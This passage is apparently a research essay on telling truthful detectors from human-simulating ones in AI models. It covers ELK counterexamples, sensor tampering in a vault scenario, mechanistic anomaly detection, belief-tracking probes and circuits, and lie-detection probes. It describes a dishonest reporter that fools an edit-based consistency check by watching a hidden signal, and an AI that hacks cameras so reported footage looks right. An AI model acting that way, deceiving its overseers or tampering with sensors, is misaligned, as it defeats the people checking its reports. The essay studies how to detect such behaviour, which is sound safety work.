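Abram Demski won a prize for using the reporter to define experiments on the predictor. Researchers start with one scene and a hypothetical, such as "what if the answer to 'Is the diamond in the room?' had been no?" They find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give that answer, then recompute everything downstream of that change. They then ask the reporter other questions and have a person judge whether the new answers make sense together.

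In the vault example, an edit that changes a direct translator's answer has to remove the diamond from the predictor's representation of the room, so the recomputed footage will show an empty pedestal. Editing only the finished footage may be enough to change a human simulator's answer, even though the diamond is still in the predictor's representation.

This works best if each answer depends on a fixed, small set of the predictor's variables. As with the running list of claims, that may not be so, and then a dishonest reporter can cheat by monitoring one part of the predictor's computation, which the center calls the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the footage. If the signal has changed, the reporter treats the change as a coded description of a hypothetical and simulates a person answering questions about it. The smallest edit that produces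 the answer "no" is now a small change to the signal, so the search picks that edit, and the other answers are perfectly consistent.

The weak point is that the search uses the answers of the reporter, the detector under test, to decide what to edit. An investigator who has located the model's representation of the diamond by other means can avoid this problem by editing that representation directly.

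### Two features that look alike

The contest's counterexamples are about what training could produce in the worst case. Marks's worry about SHIFT is more practical and arises even if nothing in the model is disguised. He expected that finding the features each detector depends on would mostly work, assuming, probably unrealistically, that the features capture everything important. But he expected the last step, in which a person judges whether those features belong, to fail completely if one detector follows what is true and the other follows what smart people think is true.

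People interpret a feature only by the passages that activate it and the words it promotes. Suppose one feature is active when a statement is true and another when smart people would call it true. The two features behave alike on every passage where smart people are right. But when smart people are wrong about a passage, a smart person reading the list of activating passages will mistake each feature for the other.

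Some bad sources would be easier to spot than this one. For example, it would be a warning sign if a detector's verdict on a factual statement depended on a feature for how educated the questioner is. But a simulator that always imitates the same well-informed person can work without such a feature.

One of Marks's two replies to his own objection was to understand features by their role in circuits, meaning which features feed them and which features they feed. The table of connections above helps here because, in a forward model, the feature for belief should receive input from the predicted footage and the feature for truth should not, even if both are active on the same scenes. Marks and colleagues had already compiled a catalogue of thousands of circuits for automatically discovered behaviors. Marks called this work slapdash and doubted that all of the behaviors were real. He left open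 whether knowing every circuit a feature takes part in helps anyone understand the feature.

His other reply was to start with problems where the judging is easy. He thought sensor tampering was the best candidate he had found, and that solving it would be almost as useful as solving the general problem. In the vault, the bad detector's output depends on the cameras in every scene, while the good one doesn't need to represent them. The investigator then only has to find out whether a detector's output depends on the model's thinking about cameras, without having to tell truth from belief. Marks considered this a fair test for interpretability as a field, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has built a benchmark for this kind of problem.

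This seems the better place to start. In a forward model, the camera question works as Marks describes. But if the model has to infer the diamond's location from footage, a detector that tracks the truth also depends on the camera. The question then has to be whether the score still follows the footage when the model has information that the footage is false.

### Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

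Even the camera question requires someone to have thought of cameras. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a plan without that requirement. Researchers would collect scenes without tampering and find an explanation for why the model predicts a diamond on camera. They would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in each new scene. Normally a diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light is reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps it for a fake between two frames, the frames look the same for a different reason, which is that the robber matched the fake to the original.

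One of the center's proposed test cases uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Two sensors monitor the cells at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In all the training examples, whenever the second sensor is triggered exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has traveled from one to the other. The task is to recognize a case where two separate gliders happen to trigger the sensors 200 steps apart. The sensor readings are identical in both cases, so a detector could distinguish them only by using the model's internal computation.

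The old explanation may also fail when the AI saves the diamond by a method that never came up in training, and researchers would then have to investigate a false alarm. More fundamentally, the plan requires that different mechanisms differ in a way someone can detect in a reasonable amount of computing time. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether they always do, and tests the idea on prime numbers.

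The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by choosing a random smaller number *a* and finding the remainder when *a*ⁿ is divided by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. Most other numbers fail quickly. For example, if *n* = 15 and *a* = 2, then 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8, not 2.

But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes for every *a*. For any prime *p* that does not divide *a*, the number *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. And 560, which is 561 − 1, is a multiple of *p* − 1 for all three factors:

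- 3 − 1 = 2, and 560 = 2 × 280
- 11 − 1 = 10, and 560 = 10 × 56
- 17 − 1 = 16, and 560 = 16 × 35

So *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 3, 11 and 17, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. (If one of the three divides *a*, then *a* and *a*⁵⁶¹ both leave a remainder of 0 on division by that factor.) The difference *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a* is therefore divisible by all three factors, and so by 561.

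Numbers like 561 are called Carmichael numbers. A prime passes the test because its only prime factor is itself, so *p* − 1 and *n* − 1 are the same number. The number 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560. Both pass, but through different mechanisms, just as a real diamond and a hacked camera can produce the same footage. Someone who searches for a number that passes the test and has a property rare among primes but common among other numbers may well end up with a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans with good predicted footage may end up with a plan that involves tampering.

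The Rabin-Miller test is a better test for primes because it also uses smaller powers of *a*. With *a* = 2, dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, the number 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. When *n* is prime, the only square roots of 1 modulo *n* are 1 and −1, so 561 can't be prime.

Christiano is bothered that there is no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to the better one automatically. People had the Fermat test for a long time before anyone found a good way to catch its exceptions, in the 1970s. Training might likewise produce a predictor whose forecasts cover both real diamonds and hacked cameras without producing anything that separates them. If no efficient way to separate them exists, no choice of training objective can produce a direct translator, and interpretability can't help either. In a sense,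 the predictor itself would not represent whether the diamond was there.

Christiano called this an extremely weird situation, and he had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that no known method could efficiently tell apart. The lack of an example didn't reassure him much, partly because nobody could say precisely what makes two mechanisms different, which makes counterexamples hard to look for. He gave about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

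The Alignment Research Center's later paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a related claim precisely. It considers reversible circuits that turn 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and a random output ends in *n* zeros with probability 1 in 2ⁿ, so a random circuit should have about 2ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros and give outputs that do too. For *n* = 10, that is about a thousand. A circuit with none would be an outrageous coincidence. The paper conjectures that every circuit with none has a reasonably short explanation that a fast program can check, and that for 99 percent of random circuits the program accepts no explanation.

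In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that finding them is tractable for neural networks at less than even. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. ARC has not recently done much work on judging behavior by its causes, because it expects finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck.

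Choosing between two detectors is easier than the problem Christiano was trying to solve. If one of them really is a direct translator, it is itself an efficient way to recognize tampering, and the investigator only has to identify it. Similarly, the Fermat and Rabin-Miller primality tests, run with enough values of *a*, agree on every number below 561, but anyone who reads the two procedures can see that only Rabin-Miller checks square roots. But if every candidate is flawed like the Fermat test, comparing their sources can at best show that all of them are bad.

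### When provenance is informative

A detector's provenance can help separate truth from human belief under these conditions:

- The model computes how things are separately from what a person would think, and something upstream feeds one of these computations and not the other.
- The investigator knows which of the two it should feed, given whether the model is predicting forward or inferring backward.
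- The investigator can recognize that upstream variable without relying on the detectors. This is more realistic for "the camera is broken" than for "this is true".
- At least one of the candidate detectors draws on the world-state computation, and its score changes in the right direction when that computation changes.
- Nobody has trained the model or the detectors to pass the same inspection, since that would reward disguise.

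## Finding the computations that track beliefs and world state

To learn whether a detector tracks the truth or somebody's belief, an investigator first has to know where the model computes each. The investigator can then label one part of the model "world state" and another "belief", and check which of them feeds each detector. Ordinary text is little help in finding these parts, because most of what people in it believe is true, so belief and world state usually match.

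Psychologists met a similar problem with children and devised the false-belief test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. Sally still thinks it is in the basket, and the child has to predict where she will look. Researchers who study language models write two versions of each story, one in which the character sees the change and one in which they don't, so that the character's belief differs but the facts don't.

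### Probes for two points of view

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used this design on Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The model reads the story and then a statement about what the pitcher contains, which gives four cases:

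| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement: the pitcher contains | True according to Noor | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | no | yes |
| no | oat milk | yes | no |

Zhu and colleagues fitted two linear probes to each attention head, one for each of the last two columns. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was actually true. Most did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor believed it, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate.

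The difference may arise because a probe could get the "world state" column right just by tracking which milk the story named last. The swap happens in both versions, so a statement is true whenever it names that milk. Noor's view is harder to predict because it depends on both the statement and whether Noor was watching.

Zhu and colleagues also pushed the activations of the best heads along the probes' directions to see whether the model's answers changed. Pushing toward "true according to Noor" changed almost nothing. Pushing toward "true according to Noor and false in fact" raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33 to 66 percent, but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95 to 85 percent. The share of stories where it got both versions right rose from 31 to 58 percent. In DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47 to 74 percent, but the share with both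 versions right only rose from 37 to 38 percent, because the push mostly shifted answers toward the outdated one, whether or not the character had seen the change.

Later, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that linear probes could also separate the combinations of belief and fact in models that take images as well as text. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports evidence that belief representations improve with model size and instruction tuning, but also that models' performance on belief tests breaks down after simple changes to the stories.

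### How a model looks up a character's belief

Probes show that information is present without showing how the model produces or uses it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) identifies most of the steps a model takes to track characters' beliefs. Its dataset, CausalToM, consists of stories in which two characters each fill a container. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character could not have seen it filled. The stories draw on 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents, so researchers can change any one element and leave the rest alone.

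Most small models did badly on these stories. Prakash and colleagues studied three models that scored above 80 percent both with and without sentences about who could see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95 percent of questions correctly without those sentences and 92 percent with them.

The model uses a mechanism called a lookback, which copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside the payload, which is content that may be useful later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model will need that content. An attention head at this later token compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens and retrieves the payload beside the matching address.

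For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the steps are:

1. The model marks each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a "first" mark, and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get a "second" mark. Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores copies of Carla's mark and the cup's mark next to the coffee's own mark.
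3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so their marks travel to the last token and act as pointers. They match the copies stored at "coffee" and bring back the mark "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. That mark now acts as a pointer itself. It leads back to "coffee" again and fetches the word. This is the answer lookback.

Prakash and colleagues tested this by patching: they ran the model on pairs of stories, copied activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as expected if the model follows these steps. For the first two swaps in the table below, the second story introduces Carla and the cup first and uses new drinks, so its correct answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The model has 80 layers, and the original answer is always "coffee".

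| What the swap replaces | At which tokens | Layers where it works | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fetched word | last token | after 56 | tea |
| The mark of the drink to fetch | last token | 34–52 | beer |
| The marks stored with each drink | the two drinks | 33–38 | beer |
| The marks of the characters and objects, with the drinks' activations held fixed | characters and objects | 20–34 | beer |

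The first swap worked in all 80 cases tested. The second is more informative, because "beer" is not the right answer to either story. The copied activation must have carried something like "the first drink", which was tea in the story it came from and beer in the story that received it. When the researchers also let the drinks' activations change in the fourth swap, the answer stayed "coffee". That also fits, because the pointer and the address then change together and still match.

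A third lookback handles sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." Prakash and colleagues took a story where Bob could not see Carla, so the answer was "unknown", and copied in activations from a version where he could. Replacing only the activations at the visibility sentence made the model answer with the drink's name at layers 10 to 23. Replacing only those at the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between these ranges neither replacement worked alone, but replacing both sets worked from layer 10 onward. This is consistent with the model fetching the information between layers 24 and 31, since changing only the pointer or only the address would leave the two mismatched. It is less certain exactly what the model fetches, but the evidence points to the mark of the character being watched.

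The other two models gave similar results. But none of the three models reliably answered the questions that depended on visibility when there were three characters instead of two.

CausalToM has a more basic limitation for choosing between detectors, because no character in its main stories has a false belief. Bob correctly believes the bottle contains beer, and Carla has no belief about it. The stories separate knowledge from ignorance, so they cannot show whether the model represents a false belief separately from the fact it contradicts. The visibility step is still a useful reference, because who saw what affects the characters' beliefs but not the facts.

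### Belief and fact in the same store

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested that conflict directly in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. In a typical input, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. The model then completes a sentence about either Anna's belief or the cup's actual color. For each kind of sentence, they searched for a small set of directions that controls the answer, meaning that copying the activation along those directions from another example changes the answer to that example's color.

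The models stored belief and fact together at the color tokens. Across three model families, the directions that controlled answers about Anna's belief kept 87 to 95 percent of their effect when applied to answers about the fact. A linear probe on the same tokens still distinguished believed colors from real ones perfectly at every layer tested. Someone relying on the probe alone would have identified these tokens as the place where the model separates belief from fact, even though the part that controls the answers does not separate them.

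The model separates belief from fact at the end of the question, using two other small sets of directions, one that selects what Anna believes and one that selects the fact. Steele and colleagues showed this by copying in the first set from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object in a third color. The model's answer switched from red to blue, the color Anna believes this cup is, in every case. If the copied activation had carried a color, the model would have answered with the third color. The set for facts worked the same way in reverse. Using the wrong set recovered at most 20 percent of the effect in the main comparison. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), extends the account from beliefs to other departures from fact, such as fiction and counterfactuals.

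This complicates provenance tracing. If a detector reads the word "blue" or "red" and its signal comes from the shared store, an investigator can't tell from that source whether the detector follows belief or fact. The model may also select between the two only when the text calls for one of them, so an investigator who found the belief reference at the end of a question would still have to check that it is active where the detector reads.

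### Outdated photographs and Python variables

"Belief" may also be too narrow a term for what these experiments find. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compares false-belief stories with two tasks that involve no beliefs. In one, somebody photographs a food truck on Elm Avenue, the owner drives it to Juniper Lane, and the model is asked where the photograph shows the truck. The other uses Python code, where changing an entry of `a` also changes `b` if `b` was created with `b = a`, but not if it was created with `b = a.copy()`.

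In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Sahin and colleagues patched each of 1,920 attention heads in turn and measured how much this changed the answer. One group of heads, mostly in layers 29 to 35, responded to whether the belief, photograph or variable was out of date. A mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. For the change from up to date to out of date, the heads' effects correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.87 between beliefs and code.

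The researchers then took 22 heads from the first group and pushed them along directions computed from each task. On belief questions, the photograph direction moved the model's preference by 23.2 points on its internal scale for choosing the next word, slightly more than the 20.9 points from the belief direction. The code direction moved it by 15.6 points. The belief direction transferred less well to the other tasks. It had 68 percent of the photograph direction's effect on photograph questions and 36 percent of the code direction's effect on code.

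So these heads track whether a record still matches the world, and a detector that draws on them is not necessarily modelling a person. The model may also have parts that are specific to belief, which Sahin and colleagues do not rule out. For the SmartVault, a general signal that a record no longer matches the world could be more useful than a signal for belief, since a hacked camera also shows something that doesn't match the room. But the photographs in these stories were accurate when taken, so the results don't show whether the same heads respond to a picture that was never accurate.

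### Truth and accepted opinion

The character in a false-belief story is missing one fact, but a human simulator might instead track what well-informed people accept. Marks worried that a feature for what such people accept could look just like a feature for truth. Opinions that were once standard but are now known to be wrong offer a partial test for telling the two features apart.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote statements for 15 personas, ten historical figures such as Charles Darwin and five generic types from a period. For each persona, 120 statements were false but standard for the time, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Another 120 were also false and on similar topics, but the persona would have rejected them. A truth probe should score the two groups alike, while a probe for accepted opinion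 should separate them.

A probe trained to tell the groups apart reached 95.2 percent accuracy. Its cosine similarity with the truth probe was −0.003, no larger than expected for two random directions. The truth probe's average score was 0.41 for true statements that the persona would have accepted, −1.10 for false statements that people of the time believed, and −0.97 for false statements they rejected. False statements therefore did not score higher when people of the time believed them.

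This is the most direct evidence that a model can keep truth and accepted opinion apart, though it has weaknesses. The probes for conflicting instructions showed that perpendicular probes can still come from the same source. The opinion probe might also be separating famous discarded theories from errors invented for the experiment. And the test covers only opinions that later writers have corrected, often in the model's training text. If today's experts are wrong and nobody has noticed, the model has no correction to learn from, and researchers can't label the statements correctly.

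Sturgeon and colleagues also measured how the truth probe's scores change when a model plays one of these people, using a scale on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character raised the probe's scores for the period's false beliefs by only 0.05, and the model defended those beliefs 14 percent of the time when challenged. A more intensive form of character training raised the scores by 0.124, and the model defended the beliefs 62 percent of the time. Emergent misalignment raised scores for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28. It also rotated the truth direction, so that a probe retrained on the misaligned model had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original. A truth reference found before fine-tuning may therefore need to be recomputed afterwards.

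Telling a model to lie should separate what it represents as true from what it is about to say. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. On simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 97 percent of the time under the truthful prompt and 10 percent under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B mostly did not comply with the deceptive prompt and was still right 92 percent of the time.

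Linear probes predicted the models' instructed answers under all three prompts, best at around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Long and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the output, though they accept that probes cannot prove it. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they trained a separate probe for each prompt and used the instructed answers as labels under the deceptive prompt. If the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, a probe can predict it equally well by tracking the planned answer or by tracking the truth and reversing the sign of its weights. A better test would train one probe under the truthful prompt and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. Its predictions should stay the same if it tracks the truth and reverse if it tracks the planned answer.

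Long and colleagues also found sparse autoencoder features that were active almost only under one kind of instruction. Deceptive prompts sharply changed the average pattern of features between layers 10 and 16 of Llama, while truthful and neutral prompts produced nearly the same pattern. But the deceptive prompt describes the assistant as "dishonest" and asks for "incorrect" judgements, and the truthful prompt uses the opposite words. Features that respond to those words would give the same result, and the researchers did not intervene on the features to test this explanation.

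### Checking a reference label

Before using a label such as "belief" or "world state" to judge a detector, an investigator should check that the label still holds in stories that weren't used to find it. Prakash and colleagues tried this with BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story. They found signs of the same lookbacks at similar layers, but in quite different subspaces, so a direction fitted to the restaurant stories would miss the same computation in Noor's coffee shop. The format of the text also matters. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a truth probe on plain text and tested it on statements in a chat format, it ranked true statements above false ones 92 percent of the time at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30.

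New stories should include some where a small change in wording reverses the belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Someone who reads the label will be wrong about the contents, unless the bag is transparent. GPT-3.5, an older model, often missed such changes. A reference for false belief should switch off when the story says the bag is transparent.

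Swapping the reference between two runs should also change only the intended answer. In Noor's story, swapping the belief reference should change the answer to "What does Noor think is in the pitcher?" but not to "What is in the pitcher?" The selecting directions pass this check, but the shared store that Steele and colleagues found does not. Even a successful swap doesn't show that the model normally uses those directions, because the search may have found ones that affect the answer only when edited. Steele and colleagues therefore removed the selecting directions from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on belief questions fell from 95.6 percent to zero, while removing a random set of directions of the same size made almost no difference.

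The last check is for simpler explanations, such as wording or how likely a statement is to appear in text. Steele and colleagues put two colors in the stories that required the model to infer a belief or report a false one, because a model can answer a question about a one-color story by copying the color. A model with three billion parameters scored 94 percent on questions about nested beliefs (what one person thinks another believes) when the story contained one color and 28 percent when it contained two. They also randomized clause order to catch models that repeat the last color. On one model, they confirmed that the belief directions still worked with "reckons" and "is convinced" in place of "believes".

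Likelihood is harder to rule out as an explanation for what truth probes detect, because true statements are usually more common in text than false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may partly track likelihood or coherence. An investigator can reduce this risk by including surprising truths and plausible falsehoods in the data, and by measuring the probability the model assigns to each statement.

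### The person who will judge the answer

Even a label that passes all of these checks describes a character in a story, but a human simulator usually imitates someone outside the text, such as the owner who watches the vault's camera or the labeller who rates an answer.

A lookback retrieves information from earlier tokens, such as Carla's name and the sentence about what Carla can see. If the prompt never mentions the judge, the model has no such tokens to look up. Any representation of its judge would have to come from its weights, through training on many judges' ratings, and could be somewhere else in the network.

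The mistakes also have different causes. Noor is wrong because Noor did not see an event, but a code reviewer may see every line that the model sees and still miss a bug. A reference based on visibility would classify that reviewer as informed, despite the reviewer's false belief. The world-state reference has a similar problem, because a story's narrator states the facts, but a model inspecting code or footage has to work them out.

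If a detector does not use the computation that tracks characters' beliefs, that is only weak evidence that it isn't imitating a judge, because the model may represent the judge in another way. The search for a model of a person inside a reporter has the same limitation.

An investigator could narrow the gap in four stages. In the first set of stories, a reviewer approves a faulty report because a page is missing. In the second, the reviewer has every page but lacks the expertise to spot the fault. In the third, the model is told that this reviewer will grade the model's own answer. The fourth keeps the task the same but leaves the reviewer out. If the same reference responds at each stage, and swapping it still changes only the model's prediction of the reviewer's conclusion, there is some reason to apply the label to a real judge. If the reference stops working at the second stage, it was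 tracking who had seen what.

For sensor tampering, Marks's question about cameras requires a reference for the camera's picture instead of a model of the judge. That reference is easier to validate because researchers can change the picture without changing the room.

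## Listing what each detector reads

After finding where a model computes the state of the world and where it computes someone's belief, an investigator lists what goes into each detector's score and compares the lists with those computations. For a linear probe, making the list takes little more than multiplication, but the list is easy to misread.

### One term per component

A probe's score *w*·*h* is a sum with one term for each component that has added to the residual stream. Suppose a probe at layer 20 scores a scene at 2.1. An attention head in layer 14 might contribute 1.6 to that score, with 0.9 from another head in layer 17, 0.3 from the token's initial encoding and −0.7 from everything else. The head in layer 14 contributes the most, so it is the obvious place to look first.

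The investigator should look at how each term varies across inputs, not only at its size in one scene. A component that adds 5 to every score has a large term but doesn't help separate "present" from "absent", because raising the threshold by 5 cancels it.

Normalization is a further complication because it lets a component affect a score even when its own term is zero. Many models divide *h* by the root mean square of its entries before the next component uses it, and some probes read the rescaled version. Suppose *h* = (1, 7), where one component supplied the 1 and another the 7. The root mean square is √((1 + 49)/2) = 5, so a probe that reads only the first entry has a score of 1/5 = 0.2. The second component's term is zero, but without that component, *h* would be (1, 0), the divisor would fall to about 0.71, and the score would rise to about 1.4.

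The usual fix is to hold the divisor at its actual value. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) does this when it splits the scores a model gives to output words into terms. In one example, the terms add up to within 0.04 of the true total of 4.31. They are therefore a fair account of how the score arose on that input, but they don't predict what would happen if someone removed a component.

### One term per feature

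The list of components shows where the signal comes from but not what it is about. A sparse dictionary helps with that. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, write the score as

*w*·*h* ≈ *f*₁(*w*·*d*₁) + *f*₂(*w*·*d*₂) + …

where *f* is how active a feature is on this input and *w*·*d* is how strongly the probe weights that feature's direction. The two factors can give very different rankings. A feature with *w*·*d* = 0.9 that is almost never active contributes nothing to most scores, while one with *w*·*d* = 0.2 and a typical activation of 10 contributes 2.

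The sum is approximate because the dictionary does not reconstruct all of *h*, and the missing part can account for most of a probe's score. Tiwari and colleagues found that it contributed 74 percent of the score in a probe for hard-coded answers to programming tasks.

The same split works on a single component's output, and it can reveal terms that cancel. In the example from *Sparse Readout Prism*, features for verifying and checking added 3.5 to the score at one layer, but other features, including those for "assume" and similar verbs, offset most of it. Someone who looked only at the layer's total would have missed both groups.

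A developer could also fit the detector directly to the feature activations, so that its weights are already a list of features. This seems to reduce accuracy only a little. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared lie detectors fitted to ordinary activations of Gemma-2-27B with ones fitted to its sparse features, and the two kinds performed about equally well. However, most of them were close to chance, so the comparison would not have revealed a large loss in accuracy.

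Each feature on the list has its own inputs, which *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces further back by making the probe's score the end point of an attribution graph.

### Subtracting one probe from another

Two detectors for the same thing will share many features, and the shared ones don't help anyone choose. If the detectors have weights *w*ᴬ and *w*ᴮ and read the same activations, the difference between their scores is

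*w*ᴬ·*h* − *w*ᴮ·*h* = (*w*ᴬ − *w*ᴮ)·*h*

so the investigator can treat *w*ᴬ − *w*ᴮ as a third probe and list its features in the same way. Anything that both detectors weight equally drops out.

Suppose both vault detectors give a weight of 0.5 to a feature for jewelry. Detector A also gives a weight of 1 to the diamond's actual presence, and detector B gives a weight of 1 to the viewer's belief. In an ordinary scene with a diamond, jewelry has an activation of 2 and the other two features have an activation of 1, so both detectors score 2. Subtracting B's score from A's gives zero, with +1 from the diamond's presence, −1 from the viewer's belief and 0 from jewelry. The investigator can therefore identify the two features that distinguish the detectors from scenes where the detectors agree, which are the only scenes available in the hard version of Marks's problem.

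Both probes must be on the same scale before they are compared. Doubling a probe's weights and threshold changes none of its classifications, but if detector B's weights were twice as large, jewelry would contribute 1 − 2 = −1 to the difference and look like a real disagreement. One remedy is to rescale both probes so that the average score gap between "present" and "absent" examples is the same for each.

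Detectors at different layers are harder to compare. A component in layer 5 feeds both a probe at layer 12 and a probe at layer 20, so the investigator can still subtract one of its terms from the other. But the features usually come from a separate dictionary for each layer, so those at layer 12 may not correspond to those at layer 20.

### When a large weight means subtraction

Even a correct list can mislead, because a probe may give a feature a large weight to cancel it out. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) raised this problem for brain recordings, where researchers often took a classifier's large weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task.

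In their simplest example there are two channels. The first records the signal of interest plus noise, such as a heartbeat, and the second records only the noise:

*x*₁ = signal + noise
*x*₂ = noise

The best classifier has weights (1, −1), because *x*₁ − *x*₂ equals the signal. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 5, the channels are 6 and 5, and their terms in the score are 6 and −5. The second channel's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, and its term is nearly as large, but the channel contains only noise.

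The useless channel can even get the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct label, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

A truth detector could treat belief as noise in the same way. Suppose a model mixes the two, so that one activation holds *W* + *B* and another holds *B* alone. Here are two probes that both give the right answer in every scene where *W* = *B*:

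| Weights on (*W* + *B*, *B*) | Score as a formula | Score when the diamond is gone but the viewer is fooled |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | *W* | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4*W* + 0.6*B* | 0.6 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the first probe correctly outputs "absent" and the second outputs "present". But the first probe's weight on the pure belief activation is five times as large in absolute value, so an investigator who rejected the probe with the larger weight would keep the wrong one. The relevant quantity is the total effect of *B* through everything the probe reads, which is 1 − 1 = 0 for the first probe and 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 for the second.

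This kind of subtraction is more likely in a detector whose training data include cases where belief and truth differ. If they never differ, belief adds no noise, so removing it wouldn't improve the fit. The second probe in the table has the smallest weights that fit the ambiguous scenes.

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to replace each weight with the covariance between that channel and the classifier's score, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. They call the result an activation pattern. In the two-channel example, the first channel varies with the score and the second doesn't (assuming the noise is unrelated to the signal), so only the first has a nonzero value in the pattern. In a simulation with 64 channels, the weights of three logistic classifiers correlated with the true map of the signal at 0.44 to 0.76, and their patterns at 0.96 to 0.99.

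Probes on language models show a similar gap. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) fitted 150 probes to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe predicted whether copying an activation from the model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. The median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and its pattern was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The patterns were also more stable than the weights. When Mehrafarin and Konstas refitted each probe on five overlapping sets of questions, the two least similar versions had a median similarity of 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns.

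Activation patterns are a good way to find where a signal is present, but they can't distinguish between two detectors that agree. A pattern depends only on the activations and the scores, so two detectors with the same scores on the ambiguous data have identical patterns on those data, whatever their weights. In the example above, both activations rise and fall with *W* in the ordinary scenes, so both probes have the same pattern. The patterns would differ if the investigator added unlabelled scenes in which the detectors disagree, as the relaxed version of the problem allows.

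### A different penalty, a different list

Most fitting procedures add a penalty on large weights, called regularization, and the developer chooses its strength. Tiwari and colleagues varied the strength for a logistic probe that classifies factual statements as true or false. The probe's accuracy on the training data stayed between 98 and 100 percent. At each strength, they compared the 30 features with the largest weights to the top 30 from a probe trained without a penalty. With a weak penalty, the two lists shared 23 features, an overlap of 0.62 (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one). With a stronger penalty they shared 18 (0.43), and with the strongest they shared 4 (0.07).

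For probes fitted by least squares, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give a formula that explains why the penalty matters so much. They first rewrite the activations along perpendicular directions that are uncorrelated with one another. The probe's weight on each direction is then

weight = covariance with the target ÷ (variance + *λ*/*n*)

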